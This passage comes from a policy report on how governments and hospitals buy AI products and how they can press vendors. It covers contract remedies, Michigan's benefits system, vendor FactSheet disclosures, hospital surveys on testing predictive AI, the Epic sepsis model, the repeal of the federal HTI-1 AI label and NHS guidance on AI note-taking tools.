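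In 2023 Baltimore, the city of Augusta in Maine and Howell Township in New Jersey sued Axon under antitrust law over its 2018 purchase of Vievu, a competing maker of body cameras, alleging that the loss of competition had raised prices. The FTC had challenged the purchase in 2020 but dropped its case in October 2023. It therefore did not resolve the problem for Axon's customers, as it did for some of Evolv's, and the local governments had to pursue their claims in court.

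Antitrust law is a slow and indirect way to get safer products. A successful suit could compensate police departments for inflated prices without changing how Axon tests its AI. It would improve safety mainly if it opened the market to new suppliers. Bundling can make it harder for a department to refuse an AI feature that the vendor adds to a package it already needs.

### Remedies

Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts whose renewal depends on performance, under the rule "no test, no renewal." They would also require vendors to submit an updated fact sheet at each renewal. This approach suits products that an agency can install quickly and replace easily, such as an office chatbot.

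Short terms make less sense for a system like Michigan's. Deloitte needed about 42 months from signing to full launch, so a three-year contract would have expired before anyone received benefits through the new software. Bidders would also have tried to recover their development costs within those three years, or not bid at all. A long contract works better when it is split into stages and the vendor must pass a test at each stage to be paid or to continue.

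Michigan did something similar before launch. Clark and Gleason told legislators that the vendor had to run every planned test and pass 90% of them to complete one phase, and that open defects had to stay below a limit. An outside company reviewing the project raised its rating from red to yellow in spring 2025, when the team was consistently meeting its dates. NFIB, a small-business association, reports in *New MI Unemployment System Launch Delayed for Early 2026* (2026) that technical problems still delayed the first launch from December 2025 into the next year.

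This is some evidence that a buyer can hold back a launch until software is ready. It does not yet show that testing produces fairer decisions, because the tests the officials described checked whether the software worked as planned, and the benefits system has been running for less than a month. Waiting also had a drawback, since the old system stayed in use during every delay.

Other remedies make it easier to leave a vendor. A buyers' handout from the Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises agencies to favor modular systems that can exchange data with other software, and to insist on rules that the state's own staff can change. The second recommendation addresses Michigan's trouble with MiDAS, which the agency could not adjust quickly. Fergusson recommends clauses that end a contract on a set date or transfer ownership of the system to the agency. Michigan planned to start taking over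 maintenance from Deloitte when the benefits system went live, which would reduce its dependence on the company if the state can find and keep the staff to do the work.

A right to export data is probably worth having in every contract, because it costs the vendor little and is hard to obtain once the agency and vendor have fallen out. It would have solved only part of Michigan's problem. The state eventually moved its records, but it spent most of the five years choosing, building and testing the replacement. Data export helps more when an agency can switch to an existing product, such as when a police department moves stored video from one company to another.

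Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agencies that use these clauses with similar agencies that do not. The best available evidence concerns whether governments enforce ordinary contract terms, and it is discouraging. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General examined how the state managed its IT contracts, which numbered about 276 and were worth $6.6 billion in January 2026. In a sample of 24 contracts, officials had not completed 156 of 287 expected monitoring reports (54%). Half of the 286 contract managers had not finished the required training, and one did not know about the assignment when the auditors called. The state also told managers to answer "agree" when a question did not apply, which made some vendors look better than they were.

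The purchasing department partially agreed with these findings. The findings cover all kinds of IT contracts, and other states may do better. But Michigan has a central purchasing office and had already been through the MiDAS scandal, so a small city with one part-time contract manager is unlikely to do much better. A clause requiring a test before renewal has no effect if nobody notices that the test wasn't done.

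Agencies can also weaken the effect of ending a contract by not disclosing the termination or the reason for it. Between October 2020 and June 2024, Michigan's central purchasing office ended six IT contracts early. It ended all six "for convenience," which requires no reason and avoids a legal fight over who was at fault, although five involved problems with the vendor's performance. Four of the six were missing from the office's report on terminated contracts, so other agencies considering those vendors might not learn about the earlier problems.

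## Interview and disclosure studies of cities and vendors

A signed contract rarely shows what a city asked for and failed to get. Two studies provide some of this information. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees who oversee AI purchases. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed both agencies and vendors, and scored 39 of the FactSheets that vendors had filled in for the GovAI Coalition. Three researchers worked on both projects, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Neither study followed a product over time to see whether one city's demand changed it for other customers, but both give a good idea of how vendors react to a city's requests.

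### Nineteen employees in seven cities

Johnson and colleagues started with people they knew in four US cities, who introduced them to others. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed to take part. In each city, they used snowball sampling, asking their first contacts to suggest colleagues who worked on buying or governing technology. This method suited the study because many cities require employees to get permission before talking to researchers, and one department was reluctant to talk to strangers. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the team interviewed 19 people for 60 to 90 minutes each and compared their accounts with the cities' purchasing handbooks and templates.

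The seven cities cover all four US census regions, and the team deliberately chose cities at different stages of AI policy, but the sample leans toward large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000, which includes almost every American town. A city that agrees to discuss AI with academics has probably also thought about it more than most. A typical small agency therefore probably has more trouble with vendors than these cities did.

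The finding that cities acquire most AI without formal competition is based on these employees' accounts. Johnson and colleagues did not count purchases, and the employees' own knowledge was incomplete. One believed the city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues knew that it had. It is plausible that most tools are acquired this way, since free and cheap ones are so common. The finding may not hold for spending, because one large contract can cost more than hundreds of subscriptions.

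Three of the seven cities had already changed how they buy AI, and several others planned to. They added FactSheet questions to RFPs, borrowed contract language from the coalition and sorted proposed purchases by risk so a few reviewers could focus on sensitive systems. The coalition's templates came out halfway through the interviews, so the study mostly captures vendors' first reactions to such questions. Cities have had more than two years since then to improve their methods.

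### What vendors refused

Vendors turned down many requests, often on grounds of intellectual property. The employees' examples include these:

| What the vendor would not provide or allow | Employees who reported it | Of these, in cities over 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures by demographic group | 3 | 3 |
| Information on copyrighted content in the training data | 2 | 2 |
| Information on whether city data would train its models | 2 | 1 |
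| An opt-out from training on the city's data | 3 | 2 |
| An opt-out from new AI features | 2 | 1 |
| Access to data collected on city employees or residents | 3 | 3 |

The numbers count employees rather than vendors or cities, so two colleagues may have described the same dispute. Still, a city's large size clearly did not guarantee that vendors would cooperate. Nobody from the smallest cities reported any of these refusals, possibly because those cities had not asked. Many employees, especially in smaller cities, felt unprepared to question vendors about AI, and vendors did not volunteer basic information. In one chatbot purchase, the city and the vendor never discussed the risk of inaccurate answers.

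In at least one case, a reviewer's authority mattered more than the city's size. The IT director who rejected a vendor for calling its performance information proprietary worked in a medium-sized city. Her review followed a policy, adopted by the city council, that made this answer unacceptable, and she said the council's backing gave her leverage. Reviewers elsewhere who could only advise lacked that leverage.

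She could stop a new purchase, but that power was of little use against a vendor the city already depended on. She is one of the three employees in the table who reported that a vendor under contract would not let the city keep its data out of AI training. There is also no sign that the vendor she rejected changed its practices afterwards, and one lost sale would give it little reason to.

Once a system was running, cities often had to test it themselves. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector still worked, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff devised their own measures. Four employees described doing such evaluations, all in cities with more than 500,000 residents. Seven others thought testing was the vendor's job. Leaving testing to vendors would spare small cities the work, but a vendor has little reason to report results that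 make its product look bad.

### AI added to software already in use

Six of the 19 employees had struggled to turn off AI features that a vendor had added to software their city needed. The vendor adds these features under an existing contract, so the city holds no new round of bidding in which it could ask questions or compare offers. In their article on accountable AI, Johnson and colleagues write that vendors increasingly add such features without notifying city staff.

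The city's main threat is to cancel the whole product. This threat is credible for a video-call service with several competitors, as when one city dropped Zoom over its AI notetaker. It is much less credible for the email and office software that every employee uses. In the simple model described earlier, the chance that such a customer leaves, p, is close to zero, so even a thousand annoyed cities might put little revenue at risk. A right to opt out in the original contract would help more, but many cities signed before anyone thought to ask for one.

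British councils also have trouble influencing vendors. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with public sector AI in the United Kingdom, including council staff and national policymakers, between June and August 2025. One said councils are "sort of at the mercy of vendors" because they cannot count on a timely response when they send feedback on the features they need. Another said the market has very few specialist suppliers, which want to add their own AI and charge councils for it. *Fault Lines* also cites more than £1 billion in public contracts for Microsoft since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the second-largest supplier. It is unclear how much of this money came from councils.

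Some British council staff avoid the official products altogether. One interviewee reported that council traffic to ChatGPT had grown by more than a thousand users a month. Others described colleagues pasting sensitive case notes into such tools, where contract clauses with approved vendors do not protect the notes.

Lyu and colleagues also found their interviewees through personal contacts and paid special attention to services for children with special educational needs, so their sample is no more representative than the American one. But British councils buy under different laws and make similar complaints, which suggests that local buyers' weakness comes partly from concentrated markets and not only from American purchasing rules. Some councils have responded by building their own tools, which most of the seven US cities could not do.

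### Scoring 39 FactSheets

The FactSheets are forms on which vendors answer questions about their products. Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025. They scored the answers with a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. An answer gets 1 point if it contains little or no relevant information, 2 if it gives useful generalities without specifics, and 3 if it is specific. Two researchers scored the answers separately and then discussed disagreements.

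Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it should not be used, with 16 of the 39 earning the top score. For training data, 22 vendors received the lowest score, 10 the middle score and 7 the top score. Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned some way to measure performance. No vendor earned the top score for performance, and none of the reported tests used a public dataset.

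The difference between a vague answer and an informative one is easiest to see side by side:

| Topic | Vague answer (score 1) | More informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of an office chatbot | "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback | Precision of 79.5%, with a target of 90% (score 2) |
| Training data | Image datasets "collected with proprietary methods" | A random sample of text from free, non-business accounts, with identifying details removed (score 3) |

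The vendor that reported 79.5% precision counted an answer as precise if it was correct and addressed the question, so about one answer in five did not meet that standard. This figure is far more useful than a claim of "high accuracy," but it makes the product look worse, and a buyer in a hurry might well choose a vendor that makes the vaguer claim. A city that wants honest figures therefore has to score vague claims lower, or it will penalize the vendors that give figures.

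Even the 79.5% answer earned only 2 points, because the vendor did not describe its test. A top-scoring answer might have added that two employees of a customer city asked the chatbot 500 questions about leave and benefits in March, and that the company repeats this test before every update. A city could then judge whether its own employees ask similar questions.

The better answer on training data, from the vendor of a writing tool, implies that the vendor trains on text from free accounts but not from business accounts. A city that reads it knows to pay for business accounts and block free ones. Disclosure can therefore protect a city's data without any change to the product, but it doesn't protect residents who use free accounts at home.

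The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether their answers were true or their products were good. They also depend on judgment, because the scoring guide was not designed for this form and the researchers had to decide which questions matched which topics. These vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition that promotes disclosure, so vendors that stayed away would probably have scored lower.

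### Why vendors disclose so little

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor employees and ten people from public agencies. The vendors worried about public records laws, which can require an agency to release documents a company has sent it. One said that such information "could get right into your competitor's hands." Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge." Small companies without a legal department were particularly cautious.

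These are good reasons to keep prompts and training techniques secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold error rates, which reveal little about how the company built the product. Some vendors probably left out their results because they had never run a proper test or did not like the outcome. A city can reduce the conflict by asking for results first, and about methods only where it needs them to interpret the results.

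Marketing also influenced the answers. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. When asked about performance, one vendor said its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Some buyers want this kind of answer. A city finance specialist told the researchers that he or she cared only about how the AI "solves the problem," not about the programming.

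Other vendors did not know the answers. Many build their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which they reach through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They often have no access to information about the model's training data or the licenses that cover it, and in those cases incentives to disclose it would not help.

### Buying a frontier model through a reseller

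Suppose a city buys a benefits chatbot from a company with 20 employees, which builds it on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models. The company decides what instructions the model receives, which documents it can retrieve, what the system logs and when it passes a resident to a human. The city can negotiate all of these. But the city has no contract with the model maker, and the company can promise only what it controls or what its own agreement with the model maker allows.

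Some demands can still reach the model maker. If the maker offers business customers a setting that excludes their data from training, the reseller can turn it on and promise the city that it will stay on. But if the city wants the model retrained because it misunderstands a local dialect, the reseller can do little more than forward the request.

The model maker also receives only part of what a city pays a reseller. In the earlier example, a $2 million bias test was worth its cost only if more than 1,400 buyers of a $7,000 chatbot pilot were certain to leave. If the reseller passes $700 of the $7,000 on to the model maker, which keeps a fifth as profit, the model maker earns $140, and it would take more than 14,000 such customers to justify the same test. Those customers would also all have to move to a different model, because the model maker loses nothing when a city switches to another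 reseller that uses the same one.

A reseller can make a more serious threat, because it can move all its customers to a competing model at once if its product works well enough on that model. Cities could use this by asking resellers to build only on models whose makers publish specified test results. A small company can comply by choosing a suitable model, but it could never retrain one. If many agencies used the same wording, model makers would have some reason to publish the results.

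Cities would need reliable public information about models to do this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a starting point. It has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, including 12 on how companies acquire data. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed how 13 organizations publicly document their models' impacts and found that several leaders were establishing documentation practices while much of the field lagged. It also warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on non-public disclosure, which would not help a city choose a reseller. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a way to trace which earlier models a model was derived from, which could help when a vendor has adapted an already adapted model.

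A city can also test a finished product without knowing anything about its training data. For example, it can ask a chatbot the same questions in English and Spanish and compare the answers. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach to human oversight in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, a paper written in Finland that does not include an experiment. They point out that staff may be unable to use a system's override function under time pressure, so they suggest having representative users try it in realistic scenarios before the agency accepts the system.

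Such tests help the city decide whether to accept a product, and they give the reseller a reason to fix its own part of the product. The results stop being valid when the model maker replaces the model, so the city also needs the reseller to report which version it uses and when that changes. A direct contract with the model maker would avoid some of these problems. California's 2026 agreement with Anthropic creates a direct relationship, but its announced benefits did not include safety terms.

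### Whether to make fact sheets compulsory

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation and should not serve as a quality test. If a vendor writes that it handles bias through human review, for example, the city can ask what the reviewers do. In one case, a city privacy specialist said that the vendor "felt safe in the relationship" and gave an imperfect but honest answer. Kuehnert and colleagues write that the agency and vendor could then improve the system together. This is the closest either study comes to showing that a FactSheet led to a better product, but the account does not specify what changed or whether other customers benefited.

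They also recommend adding independent audits, pilots and tests, and suggest that governments share their experience with particular vendors. Sharing experience takes few resources, but it does not happen automatically. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that even the Department of Defense and three other large federal agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. A small city that also lacks this requirement is unlikely to do better.

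This approach has a timing problem. In *New research*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, TechBetter expects vendors to disclose more as the relationship grows, but a city has the most bargaining power before it signs. If the vendor admits only a year later that it never tested the product in Spanish, the city may already depend on it. The city therefore has to raise the important questions before signing, and the contract should include the vendor's answers.

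Kim and Kesari propose requiring vendors to complete a fact sheet before winning a contract and before each renewal. Their fact sheet would include known limitations and bias audit results, and vendors would have to update it whenever they retrained the model. They cite New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as proof that compulsory disclosure is feasible. The law has had enforcement problems, and they conclude that disclosure should be tied to purchases, where the government has direct leverage. They do not show that making a sale depend on disclosure improves vendors' answers.

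The low FactSheet scores do not refute their proposal, because vendors filled in those forms voluntarily or to join the coalition, mostly without risking a particular sale. A compulsory form should help when a vendor has test results it prefers to keep private, but it cannot help when only the model maker has the information. It may also achieve little if the agency checks only that every box is filled, since a vendor could simply write "high accuracy". For the condition to be worth enforcing, the agency would have to require a test result and a description of the test, and give someone on its staff the authority to reject a bad answer. Small vendors might then drop out if the test cost more than the contract was worth.

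San José's compromise avoids some of this burden. According to Kim and Kesari, the city's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly and requires a FactSheet only for high-risk ones, followed by staff review and testing. The FactSheet therefore supplements the city's own assessment.

California has tried a compulsory form for generative AI, the Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), which also covered products that a bidder's subcontractors would use. Bidders had to return it with their offers, although buyers could allow extra time, according to a bulletin from the department. The state retired the form in February 2025.

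The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) require bidders to notify the state if they will supply generative AI or use it in ways that materially affect the work. The state can disqualify a bidder that fails to do so. After a notification, the agency's chief information officer must assess the risk, and the state may add special contract terms or reject the bid. California kept a basic duty to disclose but moved the risk assessment from the vendor's form to its own staff.

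The department gave no reason for dropping the form in its summary of the changes. GovTech reported that vendors had a chance to comment on the draft contract terms the previous December, but that does not show they asked the state to drop the form. The form may have produced poor answers, taken too much time or duplicated the state's risk assessment. Kim and Kesari name California as a natural place to pilot risk-based reviews, but they do not discuss why the state dropped a form much like the one they recommend.

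California's old forms could help settle the disagreement. Some companies probably completed both the state form and a GovAI FactSheet for the same product. Researchers could request the state forms and score the answers to questions that appear on both forms, without knowing which form each answer came from. If the answers on the compulsory state form were no more specific, Kim and Kesari's proposal would need a stronger mechanism than the threat of losing a sale. If they were clearly better, Kuehnert and colleagues' doubts would apply mainly to voluntary forms.

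Better answers would be of little use if agencies ignored them, so researchers would also have to find out whether agencies turned down products with poor fact sheets, and whether the products they bought because of good ones caused fewer problems in use. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

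## Surveys of hospitals

Each year the American Hospital Association, a trade group, sends an IT survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, public or private. The person who knows most about the hospital's technology fills it in. Recent surveys have included questions about predictive AI, meaning models that estimate, for example, whether a patient will miss an appointment or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The answers provide national figures on how many hospitals test these models on their own patients, but do not show whether any vendor changed a product as a result.

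### How many hospitals test their models

The best-known figures come from a 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues, which analyzed the 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

These figures probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), breaks the answers down further:

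| Type of testing | Year | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2023 | 63% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 2024 | 71% | 11% |
| Bias | 2023 | 44% | 29% |
| Bias | 2024 | 57% | 17% |
| Monitoring after launch | 2024 | 58% | 20% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to the "all or most" figures for 2023. Counting hospitals that tested any of their models, the 2023 shares were 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The share that did any testing barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but hospitals that were already testing tested more of their models.

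Many of the hospitals that did not report testing may not know whether they tested. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about testing for accuracy and 21% about testing for bias, even though the survey went to the person most familiar with the hospital's technology. 74% of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models. Sharing responsibility may catch more problems, but it can also leave nobody who knows about all of the evaluations.

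The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by size, ownership, region and other traits to represent all hospitals. Weighting cannot correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because their answers would have looked bad, so the true rates of testing may be lower.

Hospitals also report what share of their models they have evaluated using data from their own patients or health system, but each hospital decides what counts as an evaluation. A hospital that checked 50 old records could give the same answer as one that followed thousands of patients for a year. The AI questions don't cover what the evaluations found, whether the hospital told the vendor, or whether the vendor fixed anything. Adding a question about whether the hospital had requested a change after an evaluation and received it would make the survey far more useful for judging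 buyers' influence.

### Public hospitals

The survey separates hospitals that belong to state or local governments from private ones. In 2024, the two groups differed in both use and testing. The testing columns below cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and appear to count those that tested all or most of their models:

| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive AI | Test accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after launch |
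|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Private non-profit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |

Only 355 government hospitals gave usable answers about AI use, and fewer than half of them used it. The testing rates for government hospitals therefore come from roughly 150 hospitals and could easily be off by eight percentage points. The differences between government and non-profit hospitals are statistically significant for accuracy and bias testing, but not for monitoring.

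The category is also broader than local agencies. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) defines it as hospitals owned by a state, county or city. It therefore includes both a large state university hospital and a county hospital with 20 beds, and the published tables do not separate them.

Public ownership itself may explain little of the difference between government and non-profit hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey and adjusted for size, location, finances and other traits. Non-profit hospitals were 8 percentage points more likely than government ones to use predictive AI, compared with an unadjusted gap of 36 points the year before. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems were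 24 points more likely to use it than independent hospitals. Nobody appears to have published a similarly adjusted analysis of testing by public hospitals, but belonging to a system probably matters there too, because one team can test a model for several hospitals.

This may also explain the high scores of for-profit hospitals. Many belong to large chains, and if a chain's head office tests a model once, every hospital in the chain can report the test. Their rates for accuracy and bias are identical in both years, which suggests that a few companies' answers may have determined the result. Patients would still benefit from the testing, but the scores are weak evidence that for-profit hospitals as a group are more careful.

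Hospitals that built their own models reported local testing more often than hospitals that used models from their health records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that build models have staff who understand them, and they cannot assume that a vendor has already done the testing. In 2024, 35% of government hospitals that used predictive AI had built some of it themselves, compared with 54% of non-profit hospitals. Public hospitals are therefore more likely to depend on outside products and less likely to test them.

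### Why the record vendor supplies the models

In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the company that sells their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. Of these AI-using hospitals, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. A sepsis model needs a constant supply of vital signs, lab results and medication orders, all of which are already in the record. Its alert also has to appear on the screen where nurses and doctors work. A rival company needs access to both the data and the screen, and some researchers have suggested that record vendors can restrict that access.

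More than half of the hospitals in the 2025 survey used Epic, the leading record vendor. Hospitals with Epic were 21 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjustment for size and other traits. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with Epic checked all or most models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals that used other vendors. That comparison is unadjusted, and Epic's customers may simply be larger and richer.

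Replacing a record system can disrupt a whole hospital, so a hospital can hardly threaten to do it over one bad model. Suppose a hospital pays $5 million a year for its record system, including $50,000 for predictive models. It can credibly threaten to turn off the models, but that puts only $50,000 of the vendor's annual revenue at risk. If the models come free with the record system, turning them off doesn't directly reduce the vendor's revenue. In the simple model described earlier, even hundreds of dissatisfied hospitals might not make an expensive test worthwhile for the vendor.

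Dependence on one vendor may have a benefit, because an improvement to a shared model could reach hundreds of hospitals. However, such a vendor is hard to influence.

Hospitals have more choice of vendors for generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes. Generative AI depends less on structured data, so outside companies can compete more easily. In 2025, 85% of hospitals that used it had tools from a third party and 61% had tools from their record vendor. The choice varies by task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied only on their record vendor, while 83% of those with patient-facing chatbots relied only on other sources. A hospital should therefore find it easier to stop using a chatbot vendor than the supplier of its message-drafting tool.

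Use of generative AI has also grown faster than the evidence on testing. The share of hospitals using generative AI tools integrated with their record systems rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The 2025 questions also covered tools that were not integrated, and 77% of hospitals used at least one tool of either kind. Richwine and colleagues report what hospitals used these tools for and who made them, but not whether hospitals had tested them.

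### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows why hospitals need to test products on their own patients. Hundreds of hospitals used it to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays at the university's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which means that if you picked one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not at random, the model had a 63% chance of giving the first a higher risk score. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, describes the result as far below the performance Epic had advertised.

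Out of every 1,000 hospital stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model flagged about 180 stays, but only 22 of these involved sepsis. It missed the other 44 cases, or two thirds of the total. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing how it defined the onset of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This was a real change to a product with many customers, but it also gave hospitals more work. A small rural hospital might not have enough sepsis cases or staff to retrain the model well.

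Outside researchers probably had the most influence, since their results drew wide attention and identified weaknesses that Epic later addressed. But they worked at a public university whose hospital was an Epic customer, which gave them the data they needed. The hospital influenced Epic through the published results, not by threatening to stop using its software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, may have added pressure in September 2022, when it issued guidance indicating that software that warns of sepsis can count as a device. There is no public evidence that the FDA ordered Epic to change the model, or that any hospital made the change a condition of a contract.

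The case suggests an easier way to influence vendors than collective bargaining. One well-equipped public hospital can test a product and publish the result for all other customers to use. This works only if the contract allows publication, so a hospital that wants to publish should secure that right before it signs.

### The federal label and its repeal

In a 2023 rule known as HTI-1, the US government created a central standard for predictive AI in federally certified record software. Hospitals rely on this software to take part in some programs of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls the standard the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in such software.

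From January 2025, vendors that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These covered the tool's developer and funder, training data, validation, performance, and known risks. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, adds that vendors had to describe the attributes in plain language, including unsuitable uses of the tool. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. The HTI-1 rule set no minimum accuracy, so a weak model could remain on the market if the vendor described it properly.

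This requirement went further than the GovAI Coalition's voluntary FactSheet, on which most vendors gave no performance results. A health record vendor that refused to provide the information would have risked losing its certification, and with it much of its hospital business. Small hospitals did not have to negotiate for the information or even know that they could ask for it.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, later proposed to remove the requirement. Its proposal would have cut 34 of the program's 60 criteria and revised seven, as the California Attorney General (2026) noted in a letter to ONC. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It cut only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but still removed the AI label. It also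 removed the duty to manage the tools' risks, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026, as GAO confirmed in its review of the rule for Congress.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal nondiscrimination rules. The first point is probably true, but the label is mainly useful outside patient care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the change, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the label. Some commenters said the label was really for the staff who buy and oversee software. A purchasing committee might need to know who funded a sepsis model, for example, even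 though a nurse does not.

The cost argument is harder to assess because the $1.55 billion the government expects to save comes from the whole rule, and most of the criteria the rule removed or revised have nothing to do with AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the label. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, predicts that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. That would make it easier for hospitals to leave a vendor and so strengthen their bargaining position, but they would be choosing among more products with less guaranteed information about each.

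There is no good evidence on whether the label led hospitals to test more. Testing rose between 2023 and 2024, but hospitals answered the 2024 survey between April and September, before vendors had to provide the label. Some hospitals may have been preparing for the new rule, but the survey had no question about this.

The repeal means that each customer must obtain for itself a protection that all customers used to receive. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again with every model update. A large hospital system could probably get the information from many vendors, which have already prepared it for existing models. An independent rural hospital is less likely to think to ask.

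It is also an unusually good opportunity to measure buyers' influence. Researchers could save the labels that vendors provide before December 28 and check a year later which ones vendors still update. They could compare hospitals that have a disclosure clause in their contracts with hospitals that don't. If both groups receive the same updated labels, a clause in some contracts may be enough to protect all hospitals. If only hospitals with the clause receive them, separate purchases cannot fully replace the central rule.

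Hospitals will also need their own records of how well AI works. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. This difference is not an error rate, because some of it may reflect cases that the system was supposed to leave to a person. Still, a hospital that records how often staff override a tool can raise specific concerns with the vendor.

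### Shared model cards and hospital guidance

Voluntary efforts could replace part of the federal label. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies, has a model card that vendors can fill in to describe a product's purpose, data, performance and limits. CHAI designed it to fit the HTI-1 requirements, so vendors that have prepared the federal label can reuse much of their work.

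Vendors have to complete the card only if a customer insists, and a completed card can be as vague as a poor FactSheet. A hospital could ask for the card and add a requirement, such as accuracy on patients from a hospital of similar size.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety problems, bias assessment and staff training. It applies to hospitals rather than vendors, and hospitals do not have to follow it to keep their accreditation.

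Such guidance could still affect vendors through their customers. If the Joint Commission made bias testing a condition of accreditation, thousands of hospitals would need evidence at about the same time, and vendors would have good reason to supply it in a standard form. But if vendors refused, small hospitals would bear the burden. Requiring hospitals to test would be fairer if vendors also had to give them the means to do so.

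### AI note-taking in England

England combines local buying with national requirements for suppliers. Most National Health Service (NHS) hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies that can choose and buy their own software. In April 2025, NHS England, the national body that oversees the trusts, published guidance on ambient scribes, which are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note.

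Suppliers must meet national standards on clinical safety, data protection and security. A tool that summarizes consultations generally must also be registered as a medical device. The trust buying the tool has its own duties, including assessing the safety of how it will use the tool. A small trust can therefore demand a supplier's safety documents without first having to argue that it is entitled to them.

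In 2025, 73% of US hospitals used AI to document clinical encounters. The HTI-1 label was designed for predictive tools, so it offered hospitals little help with note-taking products even before its repeal. US hospitals that want the same safety documents usually have to negotiate for them.

In June 2025 a national NHS official warned that suppliers were selling tools that did not comply with the English requirements and that organizations were using them anyway. NHS England later set up a registry of suppliers, which saves each trust from searching for the same documents but relies on suppliers to certify their own compliance.

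Meeting a central requirement also does not show how well a tool will work in a trust's own clinics. A note-taking tool that performs well in quiet consultations may miss words in a crowded emergency department or when a patient has a strong accent. The trust could have clinicians check 200 notes against recordings before a wider launch, and write into the contract how many serious errors it will accept. National rules can save the trust from arguing over basic documents, so it can use its limited staff time for this kind of test.

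## Case reports from police departments

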